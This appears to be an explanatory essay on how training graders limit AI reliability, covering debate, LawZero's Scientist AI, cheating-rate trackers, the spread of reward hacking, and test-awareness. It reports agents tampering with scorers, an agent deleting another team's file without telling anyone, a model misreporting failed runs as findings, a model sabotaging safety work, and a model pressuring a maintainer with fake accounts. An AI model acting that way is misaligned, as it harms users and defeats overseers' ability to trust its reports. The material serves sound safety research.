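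Beth Barnes and Christiano described the main failure in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can give an argument with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which one. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake. Challenging a step at random succeeds only 1% of the time. Saying "one of these must be wrong" doesn't help either, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of that length. A later proposal, *prover-estimator debate* (2025), lets the second debater assign probabilities to the steps instead of finding the mistake. Honesty can then provably win, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

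*Prover-verifier* training uses a similar contest to make solutions easier to check. OpenAI researchers tried it on school mathematics in 2024. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that it also accepts. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that those solutions were clearer. But the same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produced a model that was better at misleading people. The method also relies on an answer key, because without one nobody could tell which solutions to reward as correct.

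### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, would remove the grader's verdict from training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to agents that pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the Scientist AI's central part, a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

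Ordinary training text mixes facts, errors, jokes and lies without marking which is which. LawZero's first change would be to relabel nearly all of this text as records of who said what, where and when. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would become a record that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved results would enter the data as facts.

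The second change is to what the system learns from these records. When someone makes a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible reason they made it. Suppose three websites give 12.8 as the answer to the sail problem, that such websites are right 90% of the time, and that 12.7 and 12.8 seemed equally likely beforehand. If the three worked independently, 12.8 is now about 99.9% likely. If two of them copied the third, it is only 90% likely. If the records also include a calculation showing that 12.8 cubed is too large, that overrides all three websites, and a good predictor would be nearly certain both that they say 12.8 and that they are wrong.

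The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*, which contains the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from some initial assumptions and updating them on all the data:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records, $P_0$ is the initial assumptions, which favour simpler accounts of how the world works, $y$ is the statement in question, and $x$ is its context. The training objective has to be zero when the predictor matches these probabilities and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so a real predictor would only approximate them.

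The third change is never to reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. To prevent this, developers would train the predictor only on a fixed set of past records. They couldn't choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used them. New events could enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

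The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because they are part of the world it describes. LawZero uses this for a *guardrail*. If someone asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, the predictor might estimate a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the surrounding program uses the predictor to estimate how likely harm would be with and without the user seeing it. If releasing the figure would add too much risk, the program withholds it.

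### What the theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried that training might produce a flawed predictor whose errors happen to support some harmful plan. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

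Among the predictors that random initialisation could produce, those with the same score on the training objective form a group. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. After training, each group's dangerous share is at most $C \times R$, so the average over all groups, which is the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor, is also at most $C \times R$. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million.

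The argument therefore depends on $C$ and $R$ being small, which the theorem doesn't prove. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ is small because nothing in the training signal points towards harmful outcomes, and that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the guardrail approves 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

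The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but in the example $R$ depends heavily on whether they are. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause. One flaw, such as underestimating harm whenever a user sounds calm, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a thousand had that flaw, $R$ would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues accept that their sparsity argument can fail if the harmful errors correspond to changes that barely affect the training score. They also say that searching for dangerous predictors could show that $R$ is too large but could never certify that it is small.

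The safety argument also requires that the ideal posterior itself be safe behind the guardrail, that the initial assumptions be neutral, and that nobody have selected the data to cause a particular outcome. It doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data, misuse of the predictor, or agents built with it.

An answer can also be honest in this sense and still be false. If nearly everyone who writes about a subject makes the same mistake, and no measurement contradicts them, the best explanation of the records may be that they are right.

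A deeper question is whether the predictor will interpret "the diamond is on the pedestal" as we do. In most subjects, the training data never directly show whether a claim is true, so the predictor could come to use the factual label for something close to "informed people would say this". That would make it another version of the human simulator in the SmartVault example. Bengio and colleagues reply that real facts explain far more of the data than opinions do, since one fact can account for measurements, translations and contradictory reports at once. They present this as an assumption that needs testing, and they concede that their design only partly solves the SmartVault problem, because a network may hold beliefs that it can't put into words.

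### Objections to building it

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post responding to an earlier version of the plan, objects that a system can't work out what causes what just by observing. If two things go together, either might cause the other, or a third thing might cause both. Scientists find out by experimenting, and reinforcement learning lets an AI experiment too. A commenter replied that some assumptions help a lot, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The 2026 design builds in the first assumption, and its data would also include the results of experiments that people have run. This answers much of the objection for questions scientists have already studied, but less of it for new ones, where somebody still has to decide which experiment to do.

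The post also predicts that laboratories letting their AIs explore will stay ahead of LawZero. It raises the concern that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the best answer might be to build an agent that does it. The guardrail could block that answer only if the predictor detected the danger.

An honest predictor is also easy to turn into an agent, since a simple program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then take that action. Bengio accepts this in the interview with 80,000 Hours and plans to build such an agent, with a safety goal alongside the user's. The search for a good action could also find actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, much as best-of-n sampling finds answers that a reward model overrates. Bengio would have the predictor estimate the reliability of each of its answers so that the system can reject the unreliable ones. That helps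 only if the predictor tends to rate its wrong answers as unreliable, and a search through many actions will favour the wrong answers that it rates as reliable.

There is very little evidence so far. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and lists requirements for the relabelling without giving a method that meets them. The predictor would also have to be trained from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale.

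### Tests with hidden answers

To test whether a method would work on questions that nobody can check, researchers can use questions whose answers are available to them but not to the training process. These could be forecasts of events that happen after training ends, or questions about documents that the graders never see.

To test calibration rewards, researchers could train one model on verdicts from hurried raters and another only on questions with exact answers, then test both on questions where hurried raters make predictable mistakes. The mathematics implies that the first model's confidence will match the raters' verdicts. If the second model's confidence matched the truth on those questions, calibration learned from checkable questions would be useful well beyond them. If it didn't, the method would be reliable only where an answer key already exists.

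Debate needs a test where the judge has all the information but less skill than the debaters, and where reinforcement learning runs much longer than in past experiments. Some questions should have a long, subtly flawed argument for the wrong answer. Steadily rising judge accuracy would support the idea that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. If accuracy rose and then fell while the debaters kept getting more persuasive, debate would have the same weakness as a reward model.

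LawZero's central assumption could be tested on a small scale. Researchers would choose subjects on which most people are wrong but the indirect evidence points to the truth, and remove every direct measurement from the data. They would then train one predictor on relabelled text and an ordinary language model on the same text without labels. If the predictor gave a high probability that people state a common false belief and a low probability that the belief is true, the labels would be working as intended. If the two probabilities rose and fell together, the predictor would only have learned to report popular opinion in a new way.

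## What follows for the reliability and risks of trained systems

In training, programs grade most of a language model's mathematics and software, while people or other models judge most of the rest. If training can improve a model only as far as its grader can tell good work from bad, the model should be more reliable where a program can check its answers than where a person or another model has to judge them.

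### Why competence is uneven

Cost is one reason to expect this. A checker is cheap to run, so a developer can afford millions of attempts. Human comparisons are expensive, and Aouad and colleagues' bound implies that collecting ten times as many brings only a small extra gain. A good checker also stays accurate as the model improves, while a reward model's scores become misleading once training has changed the policy enough. Progress is also harder to measure on judged work. RAND, a research organisation, notes that evaluations of open-ended tasks often depend on crude automatic metrics or costly human grading.

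The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They add that if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected or revised it.

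The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. No test suite would have caught this mistake, because the code ran correctly and only the interpretation was wrong.

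*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, so two models can match on them and still differ a lot on work that people have to judge. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a problem for using models to grade open-ended work, because their grades would reward the preferences they already have.

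All this fits the prediction, but Epoch didn't vary how the models were trained, and there are other possible explanations. Open-ended tasks may be harder, or depend on knowledge of Epoch's habits that no outsider has. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. People judge charts by eye, so a clear definition may matter more than an automatic check.

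Two games help to separate these explanations, because both require long-term judgement and have a clear result. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But they could not master the board game behind EBR-bench, a test that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in July, and Epoch suggests that they struggle to learn from experience. A clear result is therefore not enough to ensure competence. Competence also varies between fields with automatic graders. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

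Checkable rewards are probably part of the explanation, but nobody has measured how large a part. The kind of error that remains matters to users as much as the number of errors. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. They are presumably also harder to notice.

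### How often agents cheat

A system can also fail by only appearing to finish a task it knows how to do properly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents do this on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

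Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
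| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest cheating rates. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with downloadable weights fared worst on the tracker, though one of Google's closed models has the highest cheating rate.

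Every major developer now uses reinforcement learning, so the low rates count against the idea that it inevitably produces models that habitually cheat. The tracker can't show why the rates differ. OpenAI may have better graders, it may train its models specifically against cheating, or its models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

A low average can also hide frequent cheating in one scenario. An agent that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, has an average cheating rate of 0.8%. Even if the risk were the same on every task, the agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

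Measured rates of cheating also depend heavily on the tasks and on how closely researchers audit the attempts. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts when the prompt did not mention cheating. The models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Many looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files.

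Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of these instructions, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system.

The audits themselves can be wrong. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect whenever an agent uses one. This makes the count of cheating dependable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

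A model's good behaviour on one test is only weak evidence that it will behave well on another. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests for cheating, deception, flattery and similar faults. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.11, where 1 means both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

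The two companies with the lowest cheating rates have also had some of the most serious incidents. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and it says no harm resulted. The models were older and the conditions unusual, but a test of cheating on ordinary tasks wouldn't have revealed the risk.

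### How learned cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when a model learns to cheat on coding tasks, the problem may spread to its other behavior. They gave a model factual knowledge about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that had such loopholes. The model reliably learned to exploit them. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, it began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, and even tried to sabotage work on AI safety. The timing suggests that training had changed something more general than the model's coding habits.

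The shaping view's explanation is that reward strengthens whatever produced the cheating, which may include a general disregard for what people want. The same thing happened on a small scale with the model trained to answer as "Alice" on one set of labels, since rewarding her correct answers also strengthened her refusals elsewhere.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that the harm outside coding was smaller if the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable. Wichers and colleagues call this technique *inoculation prompting*. To see why it could work, suppose (with invented numbers) that a model acts as a rule-follower in 99% of attempts and as a rule-breaker in 1%, and that only cheating earns a reward.

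| Prompt | Rule-follower cheats | Rule-breaker cheats | Rule-breaker's share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention cheating | 1% | 90% | 48% |
| Allows cheating | 90% | 90% | 1% |

Nearly half of what training strengthens comes from the rule-breaker when the model has no permission to cheat. If an instruction permits cheating, it no longer distinguishes the two characters, so training can teach the model to cheat without making the rule-breaker more common. Wichers and colleagues found that models trained with such an instruction misbehaved less when it was absent.

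Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner also encouraged a model to cheat, but they removed the instruction before training on its solutions, and the trained model cheated more. Inoculation keeps the permission in the training prompt, which gives the cheating an innocent explanation. Permission is still a second-best remedy, because the model becomes skilled at cheating and a user might give it permission again.

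*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a narrower spread of learned shortcuts. Models trained in four environments, each with a different loophole, learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could reach. These shortcuts carried over to other tasks in some cases but not generally.

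In some of these runs, the models' ordinary performance scores stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen nothing wrong. Models trained to imitate a capable model's outputs also learned its shortcuts. In several cases, a shortcut was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had learned it by imitation.

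Cheating can also spread between agents without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

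Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each cheat reached three honest teammates and 44% of them copied it, one cheat would lead to 1.3 more on average, and cheating would keep spreading until few honest agents were left. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone, like Gray Swan's, could therefore badly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

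### Whether good conduct spreads too

If reward can strengthen a general disregard for rules, it might also strengthen general honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with artificial conversations designed to call for 15 good traits, such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 subject areas. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real. Under the grading instructions, the model earns reward for retracting the citation and separating strong evidence from weak.

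They replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for just as long on the normal mixture alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

They then trained a model with the extra conversations limited to health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a large improvement from a few medical conversations, but the model still cheated a great deal.

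A control run shows that the reward caused the improvement. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of the representative tests they checked. The improved model refused more requests, 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chat. But refusals don't explain the improvement, because the improved model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only questions that both models answered were counted.

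Good conduct also seemed to withstand later harmful training. The researchers trained two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been rewarded for good traits and an earlier version from before any of this reinforcement learning. On alignment questions unrelated to medicine, the earlier version's score fell by 0.46 and the rewarded model's by 0.07. The earlier version's drop is further evidence that misconduct spreads from a narrow source. But the comparison can't show that rewarding good traits provided the protection, since a long period of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

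In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents explaining why Claude should behave well, and on stories about AI systems that do, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Some of the benefits remained after later reinforcement learning.

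But Anthropic's researchers don't regard the problem as solved. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible if generalisation depends on what the training teaches. A model that learns reasons or a broad trait can apply them in a new situation, unlike one that learns only which answers pass a particular test.

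### What a good score stops showing

Most of the evidence that trained systems behave well comes from tests, and reward-seeking makes tests less reliable because a reward-seeker will act honestly whenever it infers that honesty is being graded. Højmark and colleagues compare this kind of problem to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Such a classifier can score well until it is used on X-rays from other hospitals.

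Suppose an honest model passes a test 95% of the time, and a reward-seeker passes 95% of the time if it recognises the test but 20% of the time if it doesn't. The last column shows how much a single pass raises the odds that a model is honest rather than reward-seeking.

| Reward-seeker recognises the test | Reward-seeker passes | A pass multiplies the odds of honesty by |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 4.75 |
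| Half the time | 57.5% | 1.65 |
| 90% of the time | 87.5% | 1.09 |
| Always | 95% | 1 |

In the last row, the test still catches models that are dishonest regardless of the grader, but it can't separate honest models from reward-seekers. More tests of the same kind don't help in that case. Ten independent passes would multiply the odds that a model is honest rather than reward-seeking by about 150 if a reward-seeker recognised half the tests, by 2.3 if it recognised 90% of them, and by 1 if it recognised them all.

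Penalising a model for failing honesty tests can make this worse, because a reward-seeker may just learn more about what graders reward, as the late version of o3 did from the fake documents. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on its Fable 5 model, which found that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

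When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario from the British incident, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could reflect better values, better detection of tests, or both.

Realistic tests reduce the ambiguity because a model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 tests in the OpenAI study used material from real use of the company's products. The model rewarded for good traits did better on 14 of them, so its improvement wasn't confined to artificial prompts. However, its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 on all 53. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that awareness of being tested may have contributed, though the two sets of tests also measured different things. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which prevents models from memorising them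 but may not stop them from recognising the kind of test.

### Questions nobody can check

In mathematics or programming, people usually discover a grader's mistake eventually, when a program crashes or another mathematician finds a gap in the proof. For a forecast about 2070, that could take decades, and for many questions in philosophy it may never happen.

Developers can train a model on forecasts that resolve within months and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. But short-term accuracy may not distinguish between theories that make different predictions about the distant future. Suppose a quantity now stands at 1 and is growing by about 10% a year. If one model predicts that this growth will continue indefinitely and another predicts that it will level off at 100, their forecasts for the next few months will be nearly identical.

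| Years ahead | Growth continues | Growth levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.104 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 |
| 50 | 148 | 60 |

After one year, the two models' forecasts differ by about a tenth of a percent, which random variation would easily hide. A grader that scored one-year forecasts perfectly would give both models almost the same reward, even though one model's forecast for the fiftieth year would be off by a factor of about 2.5.

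Old data can help a little. A developer could train a model only on text from before 1990, then score its forecasts for 2020. The difficulty is that the answers to such questions depend on the same few events. If $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they give about as much information about a model's average error as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about ten. The world has had only one history, so writing more questions about the same thirty years would hardly help.

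Philosophy lacks even this check. Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about ethics and 70% prefer the first. A reward model trained on these comparisons scores the first answer higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives the first with odds of $e^{0.85/\beta}$ to 1, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

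| Penalty $\beta$ | How often the model gives the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

When the penalty is weak, a view held by a moderate majority of raters appears in nearly all of the model's answers. People who consult the model may conclude that the question is settled. If later raters have learned some of their philosophy from such models, the next round of comparisons could show a larger majority even though nobody has found a new argument.

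No one could tell from the training record that the majority was wrong. The independent checks that Moya and colleagues recommend wouldn't help either, because in philosophy the checkers have no better access to the truth than the graders.

Graders can still check whether an argument is valid, whether it misreports an opponent's position, and whether the model gives compatible answers to related questions. Rewarding these would remove some errors, but a valid argument can start from a false premise, and views that are consistent with each other can all be wrong. A developer could also reward the model for describing the disagreement accurately, since graders can use surveys to check a claim that 70% of people hold some view. This would stop the model from presenting a contested view as settled, but it wouldn't show which view is right.

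Beyond that, users have to rely on habits the model acquired elsewhere, such as looking for counterexamples and admitting doubt. The OpenAI results give some reason to hope that such habits carry over between subjects. But every test in that study had a grader, and a reward-seeker would behave differently from an honest model mainly when it expected no grader. Even when an answer can't be checked, a reward-seeker might expect someone to judge how it sounds, and would write to sound good to that person.
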